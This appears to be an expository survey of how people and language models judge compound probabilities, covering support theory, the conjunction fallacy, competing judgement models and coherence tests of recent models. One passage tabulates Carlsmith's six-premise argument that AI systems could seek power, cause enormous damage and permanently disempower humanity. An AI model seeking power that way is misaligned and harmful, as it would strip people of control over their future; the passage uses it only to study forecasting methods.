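The formula uses the same two supports whichever hypothesis the question is about, so the judged probabilities of two complementary hypotheses should add up to 1. Any reliable departure from 1 contradicts the formula. Macchi and colleagues (1999) asked some people how probable it was that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 1. Most people presumably know little about either freezing point, so each claim may have seemed poorly supported on its own.

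Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, found that, on average, people comparing two events judged the more familiar one more likely, but also judged its complement more likely than the other event's complement. Both judgments can't be right, because if A is more probable than B, "not A" must be less probable than "not B". The proposed explanation is that people attend mainly to evidence for the hypothesis in the question, which is easier to find when the subject is familiar.

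Unequal attention to two complementary hypotheses can push the sum of their judged probabilities above or below 1. Suppose each hypothesis has a support of 10, but people count only 80% of the support for the one the question isn't about. Each hypothesis then gets 10 / (10 + 8) = 0.56 when the question is about it, and the two add up to about 1.11. If people instead discount the hypothesis the question is about, each gets 8 / (8 + 10) = 0.44, for a total of about 0.89. Narens (2003) rebuilds the foundations of support theory in a broadly similar way, giving an event one strength as the focus of a judgement and another as its context. This gives up the original theory's simplest prediction, that the two probabilities add up to 1.

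### A prediction for reasoning in steps

None of these experiments involved reasoning in steps, but the formulas imply a prediction about it. If people or language models judge solutions as support theory describes, the probabilities they give when asked separately about each way a solution can fail should add up to more than the probability they give for failure as a whole.

If at least one step in a four-step solution is wrong, exactly one step contains the first mistake. The four statements from "the first mistake is in step 1" to "the first mistake is in step 4" are therefore mutually exclusive, and together they cover every way in which at least one step can be wrong. Coherent probabilities for the four statements would add up to the probability that at least one step is wrong.

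Suppose that "every step is correct" has a support of 28 and each of the four possible places for the first mistake has a support of 3. The packed description "at least one step is wrong" has a support of 7, less than its parts' total of 12. The direct probability of a mistake, judged by asking about the whole at once, is 7 / (7 + 28) = 0.2. When the question is whether the first mistake is in step 1, the alternative, "anything else", has a support of at most 9 + 28 = 37, so the judged probability is at least 3/40, or 0.075. The answers for the four steps then add up to at least 0.3. If "anything else" has a support of only 27 each time, each answer is 3/30 and the total is 0.4, twice the direct probability. This total is a composed probability, which is calculated from the probabilities of the parts.

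The same argument applies if someone divides a step in two. The probabilities of a first mistake in each half should add up to at least the probability for the original step, so the composed chance of failure should rise or stay the same as the steps get smaller. The same text could therefore produce different totals if one method of splitting a trace counts a paragraph as one step and another counts it as three.

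A fair test needs mutually exclusive parts. A solution can contain both an algebra slip and a misreading of the question, so coherent probabilities for those two kinds of mistake may sum to more than the probability of at least one mistake. The whole also has to be "at least one step is wrong" rather than "the final answer is wrong", because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. Conditional step probabilities need an additional assumption because they compare one step's failure with that step's success, and support theory has no rule that connects this comparison to the support for the whole solution.

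The theory also predicts that naming possible alternatives lowers confidence in the focal hypothesis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend this to physicians as a way to reduce overconfidence. For a solution, it would mean listing specific possible errors before asking whether every step is correct. The experiments with atypical examples suggest that the choice of errors matters, because listing a few far-fetched ones might distract from the likely ones and raise confidence. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help, because Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity in frequency judgements.

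Support theory describes how people judge probability, and whether it also describes language models would need to be tested by unpacking descriptions given to the models. The commercial model Jev gave three outcomes probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, which fits the theory but would also fit a general tendency to overestimate whatever the question is about. Redelmeier and colleagues' test with complements could help distinguish these explanations. Support theory predicts that separate questions about whether an outcome will happen and whether it won't will get probabilities that add up to 1, while a general tendency to overestimate would push the total above 1.

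## How people judge conjunctions, disjunctions and chains of events

"Every step is correct" is a conjunction, and "at least one step is wrong" is a disjunction. Support theory mostly concerns alternatives that exclude each other, but the steps of a solution can all be correct together. "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, because A is true in every case where both are true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave people questions designed to lead them to break this rule, and most did. Breaking it in a direct comparison is called the conjunction fallacy.

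### The Linda problem

The best-known of these questions describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

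Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well each description fits Linda and report that as its probability. Another 88 students ranked eight descriptions of her by how closely she resembled a typical member of each group. In 85% of these rankings, "feminist bank teller" fell between "feminist" and "bank teller". When people ranked the same list by probability, the average ranks correlated at 0.98 with those for resemblance. When the question described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

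One objection is that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", which could well be less probable than her being a feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read the shorter one that way. The feminist bank teller still got the higher rating from 82%. When the shorter statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. So misreading may explain part of the effect, but probably not all.

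Experts made the mistake too. Physicians ranked how likely various symptoms were in several cases, such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked a pair of symptoms, one typical and one unusual, above the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 said they hadn't assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. Training in statistics helped in some versions of the task. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the nine-point scale. But when the two statements were part of a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as beginners.

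Money had mixed effects on how often people made this error. When people were asked which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the one saying she was a feminist bank teller. In another experiment, students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and 65% of those playing for a real $25 chose a sequence that could appear only if a shorter one on the list also appeared. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda question with small payments and found that far fewer people made the error than the original 85%, and fewer still when they could discuss the question in groups of two or three.

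Rewording had a larger effect on a question about a health survey. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group got the higher figure from 65% of respondents, but from only 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. Asking first for the number over 55 reduced the rate to 11%. People sometimes quote these figures as if they came from the Linda problem, where the error proved much harder to correct. Frequency wording doesn't always help. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, found little difference between the two wordings when they asked about the weather in Ireland.

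People also make this mistake when one event explains another, which is closer to reasoning in steps. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion provided a plausible cause for the suspension, so the combination seemed more likely. A written derivation might raise confidence in an answer in the same way, though its extra steps, unlike the added invasion, can also be real evidence for the answer.

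### Chains of events and missing branches

The conjunction rule only limits the probability of a whole. For independent events with known chances, the exact value is their product, so researchers can measure how far people's judgements are from it. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets on one event and bets on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

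- drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, with a probability of 0.50
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time, with a probability of 0.9⁷ = 0.48
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row rather than on the single draw, and on the single draw rather than on at least one red in seven. In both cases they chose the less likely bet. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are biased towards the probabilities of its components, so they overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions.

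Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, in which people start from the stated chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough from it. They expected the same bias to make planners too optimistic, because a project succeeds only if every stage does, and to make people underestimate the risk of failure in a nuclear reactor, where any one of many parts can cause it. A long solution is like the project in that every step has to be correct. If it has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%, but someone who starts from 95% may well give a higher estimate.

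How much people underestimate disjunctions depends on the scenario. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked people to imagine drawing 20 times, with replacement, from a jar with one red marble and 19 blue ones. The chance of drawing red at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, but the average estimate was 42%. Others imagined pressing a button 20 times, with a 1 in 20 chance of a prize on each press. The chance of at least one prize is also 64%, but their average estimate was 19 percentage points higher than the estimate for the jar and didn't differ significantly from the correct value.

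In two other versions, people overestimated the chance of winning with repeated button presses. In one, 71 of 100 people chose 100 presses with a 1% chance each, which win 63% of the time, over a single press with a 65% chance. In the other, people divided 100% among winning no prize, one prize or more than one. They gave only 25% to no prize, when the correct figure was 37%. The corresponding group for marbles gave 62% to drawing no red marbles.

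Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine a store of prizes that must eventually come out, and that putting each marble back interrupts this thought. Even if they are wrong, anchoring on the chance of a single try can't explain why people overrated the button, because that chance was only 1%.

The marble problems give people all the information they need, but with a real fault, people also have to think of what could have gone wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), studied this with a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. Its seven main branches included the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches. Others saw a tree with three branches missing, and should have assigned all the breakdowns from those branches to "all other problems".

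People who saw the shorter tree moved far too few of the missing branches' breakdowns to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse. Suppose the missing branches account for 40 of the 100 breakdowns and "all other problems" for 8. People who see the shorter tree should assign 48 to "all other problems", but an increase of half the right size would bring it to only 28. They would assign the other 20 to the causes still listed. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject make a smaller error of this kind but don't avoid it.

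Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when the tree split it into two, as support theory predicts. Someone who checks a solution against a list of possible mistakes will probably make the same kinds of errors. For example, if the list leaves out misreading the question, they may not raise the probability they assign to "other mistakes" enough to account for it.

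### Averaging, noise and sampling

Three of the rival explanations come with formulas simple enough to compare. The oldest is averaging, where people judge each part and then take a weighted average instead of multiplying:

judged P(A and B) = w × (lower part) + (1 − w) × (higher part)

Morier and Borgida's results for Linda, which Busemeyer and colleagues report, fit this formula well. The mean judgements were 0.83 for "feminist", 0.26 for "bank teller" and 0.36 for both, which the formula gives with a weight of about 0.82 on the lower value. An average of two different numbers always exceeds the lower one, so the formula predicts the conjunction fallacy. Averaging also explains why people judged "feminist or bank teller" (0.60) less likely than "feminist". Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that such mistakes are very common and follow the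 pattern averaging predicts.

But if people averaged, they would commit the fallacy on almost every conjunction, and on many they don't. In results that Busemeyer and colleagues collect, people's mean estimates were 0.76 and 0.69 for two likely events and 0.67 for their conjunction, which is below both. Averaging also ignores how the parts are related. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man, Mr F., from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the conjunction was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55, only 29% made the mistake, although the probabilities of the two parts hadn't changed.

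Costello and Watts propose instead that people follow probability theory but make random errors. In their model, someone who wants to know how often it rains searches their memory of past days and counts the rainy ones. Each time they check a day, there is a probability d that they misread it, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. The average judgement is then:

mean judged P(A) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

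For example, if people remember 100 days, 20 of them rainy, and d = 0.1, they count 18 of the rainy days correctly and mistake 8 of the dry days for rainy ones. The total is 26, so they judge the probability of rain to be 0.26 instead of 0.20. Random errors therefore cause a systematic bias. They raise low probabilities, because there are more dry days to misread than rainy ones, and lower high probabilities for the opposite reason.

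In this model, the conjunction fallacy occurs when errors happen to raise the judgement of a conjunction above the judgement of one of its parts. If it was both rainy and cold on 15 of the 100 days, the average judgement for "rainy and cold" is 0.22. Single judgements vary around their averages with a standard deviation of √(d(1 − d)/100) = 0.03, so "rainy and cold" will come out above "rainy" about 17% of the time. This rate rises as the two true probabilities get closer, up to 50% when they are equal.

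That limit makes the Linda result hard to explain. Costello and Watts reply that rates above 80% are artificially high, and that experiments with less ambiguous wording usually find rates between 10% and 50%. They add that the limit would disappear if people misread conjunctions more often than single events. The simple model has more trouble explaining people's average judgements, which were 0.36 for the feminist bank teller and 0.26 for the bank teller. With equal error rates, the average for the conjunction shouldn't be higher except by chance in a small sample.

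In the third account, the Bayesian sampler, people correct for having too few examples. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that someone judging an event imagines N cases, counts the number S in which it happens, and adjusts the result with a prior of strength β:

judged P(A) = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, someone who imagines the event in all eight cases answers 9/10, not 1. This is sensible because eight cases can't establish certainty. The adjustment makes single judgements more accurate on average but leaves them incoherent as a set. If an event splits into three parts that exclude each other, the person adds the same correction to each part, so the parts' probabilities add up to more than the probability of the whole event.

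The sampler's average judgement is (N × P(A) + β) / (N + 2β). With d = β / (N + 2β), this is exactly the noise formula, and d = 0.1 in the example. The two models therefore make the same average predictions for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, though the bias results from mistakes in the noise model and is a reasonable correction in the sampling model.

The two models predict different judgements of conditional probability. Suppose it snows on 10% of days, with frost on 90% of snowy days and 10% of the others. In every 100 days, someone with d = 0.1 who searches their memory for snowy days finds 9 of the 10, along with 9 others that they misread as snowy. Because half the days they examine had no snow, they judge the probability of frost given snow to be only 0.50 on average. A sampler who imagines only snowy days would answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82. In two experiments by Zhu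 and colleagues, their sampling model fitted people's average judgements better. The difference matters for reasoning steps because a step's conditional probability covers only cases where the earlier steps were correct, and someone who keeps including other cases will misjudge it badly.

In Busemeyer and colleagues' quantum model, considering one question can change how a person sees the next. Someone who first thinks of Linda as a feminist may then find it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. The model therefore allows people to judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, even when their judgements are averaged.

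### The addition test

Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from an equation that holds for any two events:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If people's judgements follow the noise formula, the four biases should cancel, even though each judgement is wrong. The table gives an example with d = 0.25.

| Weather | True probability | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.60 | 0.55 |
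| Windy | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cold and windy | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cold or windy | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The judgements give 0.55 + 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.60 = 0. Two are added and two subtracted, so the extra d in each cancels out. Other sums should leave a known remainder. "Cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" together cover all cold days, so their true probabilities, 0.20 and 0.40, add up to the true probability of "cold", 0.60. Their average judgements, 0.35 and 0.45, add up to 0.80. Subtracting the average judgement for "cold", 0.55, leaves 0.25, which is d.

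In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the corresponding disjunction fallacy in 51%, but the four-part sum averaged only 0.66 points. People who made more of these mistakes didn't have averages further from zero.

The second experiment fit the predictions less closely. The same sum averaged −3.90 points over 594 cases, and a second sum that should also be zero averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts report that the two together average −0.01, but only because the departures cancel out. If the 594 values were independent, −3.90 would be more than three standard errors from zero, but each person supplied nine of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Both departures are still small compared with the sums that should not be zero. Four sums that should equal d averaged between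 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should equal 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7.

Several different models of judgement pass this test. The four-part sum is zero for any model in which the average judgement is the same straight-line function of the true probability for every event. The Bayesian sampler is such a model, so the test can't show whether the bias comes from errors or from a sensible correction. Plain averaging passes too. If people judge both "A and B" and "A or B" as the average of their judgements of A and B, those two judgements add up to the sum of the judgements of A and B, so the four-part sum is again zero. This casts doubt on Costello and Watts's argument that only people who follow probability theory would produce the cancellation.

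The sums with remainders distinguish the models better. If people also judge "not windy" as 100 minus their answer for "windy", equal averaging predicts remainders of 50 and 100 points, about twice the observed ones. Giving more weight to the less probable part of a conjunction lowers these predictions. But Nilsson and colleagues' version of that idea, which adds noise to the weighted average, implies that people with noisier judgements commit fewer fallacies. Costello and Watts found that they committed more, with a correlation of 0.57 for conjunctions.

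The test also doesn't cover every kind of question. For the Linda problem, the averages give 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.13 instead of 0. People have long experience of cold and windy days, but they have probably never met a feminist bank teller who studied philosophy. They probably recall examples when they can and judge by resemblance when they can't. If so, no single formula will fit both kinds of question.

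### Does breaking a question into parts help?

If people misjudge the probability of a compound event, an obvious remedy is to ask them for the probabilities of its parts and multiply those for them. This guarantees that the overall probability agrees with the parts, but it is only as accurate as they are.

Whether multiplying step probabilities improves on a direct judgment depends on whether the error comes from anchoring or noise. Suppose ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be correct, so the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%. Someone who anchors on 95% will give a direct probability that is too high, and multiplying the step probabilities would correct it. Someone with a random error rate of d = 0.05 will give a direct probability of about 0.59, which is nearly right, but will judge each step at 0.905 on average, which gives a composed probability of 0.905¹⁰ = 0.37.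 In both cases the direct probability is higher than the composed one, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong.

Bar-Hillel's bets favour anchoring, because under the noise formula people's estimates for seven reds in a row would average below 0.50, giving them no reason to prefer that bet. But people were told what the bags contained, so they didn't have to estimate the probability of each draw. When people must estimate each part from memory, noise can distort the judgment ten times instead of once.

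Most research on the remedy has been about estimating quantities, such as how many packs of cigarettes a country smokes in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), reanalyzed two earlier studies and ran new experiments with 280 people. They found that breaking a quantity into factors improved estimates when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates worse for other quantities.

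A rough calculation suggests why. If the errors in five factors are independent and equally large, the typical error of their product on a logarithmic scale is √5, or about 2.2, times the error of one factor. Splitting the question therefore helps only if the error of a direct guess is more than 2.2 times the error of a guess at one factor. That is plausible for a number in the billions, which most people can't picture, but not for the population of their own town. Errors in the same direction are worse, since five factors that are each 20% too high make the product about 2.5 times its true value.

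Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people to assign probabilities to a range of possible values, as decision analysts do. Breaking the questions into parts did not make the answers more accurate or better calibrated. This is the more relevant result for confidence in a chain of steps, although it still concerns uncertain quantities rather than the chance that an argument is correct.

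Asking about the parts can also help by showing people how the claims are related. In the health survey, violations fell from 65% to 31% when people estimated the percentage of men over 55 before judging the combined group, even though no one multiplied anything. This made their answers more coherent, but Tversky and Kahneman didn't test whether it made them more accurate.

### Multiplying the stages of a forecast

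Forecasters face the same choice when an outcome seems to require several events in sequence. In a much-debated example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that plan and act on goals | 65% | 65% |
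| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

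Carlsmith's original estimate was therefore about 5%, later raised to more than 10%.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected to this style of argument, calling it the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the chance of surviving all six is about 2%. Trump's winning the nomination doesn't by itself refute a 2% estimate, but the example illustrates the three mistakes Yudkowsky had in mind.

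The first mistake is forgetting that success at one stage is evidence about the next. For example, a candidate might be equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second rises to 82%, and for later stages it approaches 90%. The chance of surviving all six stages is ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 27%. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives only 2%, because it uses the marginal probability of surviving each stage instead of the probability conditional on having survived the earlier ones.

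The second mistake is avoiding high probabilities. If six stages should each get 95% and a cautious forecaster gives them 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both predict this caution. The third mistake is ignoring other routes to the same outcome. The product covers only the route that goes through every listed stage.

Formally, Carlsmith's estimate avoids the first mistake, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. It is harder to check whether the numbers fully reflect those premises. To judge the fifth probability, a person has to imagine that AI systems have already caused enormous damage, and consider what that implies about how capable they are and how well people have controlled them. Someone who keeps thinking of today's world will probably give too low a figure.

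The best reply to Yudkowsky is that people who don't multiply usually make the opposite mistake. In the Linda problem, the 1982 forecasts and Bar-Hillel's marbles, people overrated a conjunction when they judged it as a whole, and a detailed story of catastrophe might seem too likely for the same reason. Setting out the premises also shows where people disagree. When reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for the same premises, their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%, so splitting the argument into premises doesn't force a low answer.

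The result can still depend on which outcome someone divides into stages. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that survival requires many things to go right, while disaster can come about in many ways. If someone lists six conditions for a good outcome and gives each 70%, the product is 12%. Adding 5% for catastrophe gives 17%, but the total should be 100% because one or the other must happen. The missing 83% belongs to routes that neither list includes or to stages whose probabilities are too low, and someone who makes only one of the lists won't notice the gap.

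## Language models' judgments of conjunctions, disjunctions and complements

Researchers can ask a language model the questions that people misjudge, and repeat them thousands of times in new sessions so that it has no record of its other answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with Costello and Watts's sums in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about politics and society, and half were about the weather, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, both, or at least one.

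"Rainy" and "cold but not rainy" exclude each other and together cover "rainy or cold", so their probabilities should add up to the probability of "rainy or cold". In all four models, sums of this kind came out too high on average. As with human judgements, the errors were small when a sum added as many judgements as it subtracted, larger when it added one more, and larger still when it added two more. The bigger model in each family had smaller errors, but none of the four was coherent.

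This is weaker evidence of human-like judgement than it seems. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern, with errors of 0, 0.5 and 1. They therefore also asked each question five times, with the model sampling its words at random from its own probabilities, and measured how much the answers varied. Answers that averaged near 0.5 varied more than answers that averaged near 0 or 1, so a plot of variance against mean looks like an upside-down U, as it does for people.

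The Bayesian sampler predicts this shape. With eight samples and a prior of strength 1, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.14 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.08 for an event with a probability of 0.9. But almost any source of variation would produce a similar curve, because answers must lie between 0 and 1, so they can't vary much when their average is close to either limit.

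Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the sampler from random noise. They prefer the sampler because predicting the next word can be written as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model averages over possible values of the event's probability. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the average should be pulled towards 0.5, as the sampler requires. The four models they tested date from 2023, and newer models make some of these errors less often and differ from the human pattern in other ways.

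### Familiar and unfamiliar conjunctions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested five models on 50 questions about conjunctions. Mistral Large gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts in 10% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5%. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The questions formed only ten sets, so a model that scored 0% could still have a true error rate of several per cent.

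GPT-5 did less well on a harder task. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent Patterns of Probabilistic Reasoning in Humans and GPT-5*, gave it questions that people had answered in an earlier experiment. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, quotes the violation rates as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people. GPT-5 sometimes rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but unlike people, it never rated a conjunction as more probable than both parts.

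These rates could mislead if a model has seen the questions before. The Linda problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can give the right answer without applying the rule. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial model Jev on an original question and an edited one. Both questions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. They asked each question 500 times, half the time with the conjunction listed first.

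Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original and incorrectly in all 500 trials of the edited version, where it gave the correct option an average probability of less than 3%. Because these trials repeated a single question, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more, varying the subject, language, grammar and plausibility of the added event. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 trials. It was right every time on eleven of the new questions and wrong every time on nine. On two of the 30, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the options changed.

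Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Jev memorised the original. They describe the edited version only in general terms, so a reader can't tell whether the edit changed just the names or also made the conjunction more tempting. Jev also had perfect scores on eleven unfamiliar questions, which shows that it can get a question right without having seen it, unless something else about those questions favoured the correct option.

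Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, used a design that is better at detecting memorisation. They edited 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons meet in pairs, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. Models from 2024 and 2025 did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated steps from the original solution. Malek and colleagues then rewrote some of the easy puzzles as new stories, for example with football fans instead of chameleons. Every model did better on these, so at least some of their errors came from remembering the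 original puzzles.

Jhang's test avoids famous wording and uses new characters. One is Tomasz, 34, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave such conjunctions clearly lower probabilities than the unlikely part alone. This order is correct, although an average can hide individual mistakes. These general-purpose models therefore seem to apply the rule to new characters more reliably than Jev, which makes fast decisions without writing out reasoning.

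A model can also pass a conjunction test by always answering no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from statements containing words like "probably". If A is probable and B is probable, it doesn't follow that A and B together are probable, as the preface paradox shows. A model that always answers no gets this question right, but it also wrongly denies that A is probable when told that A and B together are. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer was yes and questions whose correct answer was no. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Most of the 29 had downloadable weights, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models.

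### Probabilities of success and failure

Support theory and the noise formula both imply that the probabilities given to an event and its complement add up to 1 on average, so an average total above 1 would suggest a general tendency to overestimate.

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios with no stated odds, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar. They asked 16 models for the probability that things would go well and, separately, for the probability that they wouldn't. For 14 models, the two probabilities added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average totals were 95% and 92%. When a scenario stated the odds, the totals were exactly 100%.

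Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% "optimism" and a total below 100% "pessimism". But swapping the answers for success and failure doesn't change the total, so it can't show which outcome a model rates as more likely. The table gives the average answers, in per cent, for six of the models.

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57 | 56 | 113 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 56 | 110 |
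| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 56 | 106 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54 | 51 | 105 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48 | 56 | 104 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 49 | 92 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. A simpler reading than optimism is that most models lean towards agreeing with the statement in a question, whatever it is, and Sonnet 4.6 leans slightly towards disagreeing. This fits Hasan and colleagues' finding that many models are biased towards yes or towards no, regardless of the logic.

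Whether a model's total is above or below 100% seems to depend on how its developer trains it after it has learned to predict text. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of several older open models from before and after this later training. The training lowered the total in all five Qwen pairs (from 116% to 100% in Qwen3-14B, for example) and raised it in all four Llama pairs (from 94% to 119% in Llama-3.2-3B, for example). The starting totals for the two largest Llama models are less certain because many of their answers from before the later training were unusable. Even so, these results make it hard to attribute a model's incoherence to next-word prediction alone, as Zhu and Griffiths proposed. All four models that Zhu and Griffiths tested were chat models, which had also been through this kind of later training.

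Imannezhad and colleagues report that GPT-5's probabilities for complements were almost perfectly coherent, while GPT-5.4's probabilities in the table total 110%. Both results may be right, since the models and questions differ. But a model that handles complements well in one set of questions may handle them less well in another.

### Betting against stock forecasts

These tests check one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar's Dutch book measure covers every rule that connects a set of probabilities. They applied it to stock return forecasts from 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude 5, Gemini and DeepSeek, with 365,100 questions in total.

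A model saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and had to forecast the next day's. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. Each question asked for the probability of one event, in a separate session. For 100 combinations of a stock and a date, the researchers then looked for the most profitable set of bets against the answers:

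guaranteed profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j and 0 otherwise. The stake bᵢ is the amount bet on event i, and it is negative for a bet against the event. The formula finds the stakes that maximize the bettor's worst result across the ranges. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

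In the forecast with probabilities of 0.4000 for the smaller fall, 0.3833 for the smaller rise and 0.8167 for either, the third probability exceeds the sum of the first two by about 0.033. The best stakes are one third of a dollar on each of the first two events and one third against the last, which guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The smallest change that makes the probabilities coherent is also 1.1 percentage points each, which raises the first two to about 0.411 and 0.394 and lowers the third to about 0.806.

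The most coherent model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, which is small but about 40 times what rounding could produce. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 19.9 cents, so making its forecasts coherent would require moving at least one probability by about 20 points. The models differed far less in accuracy than in guaranteed profit, which varied roughly a hundredfold. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

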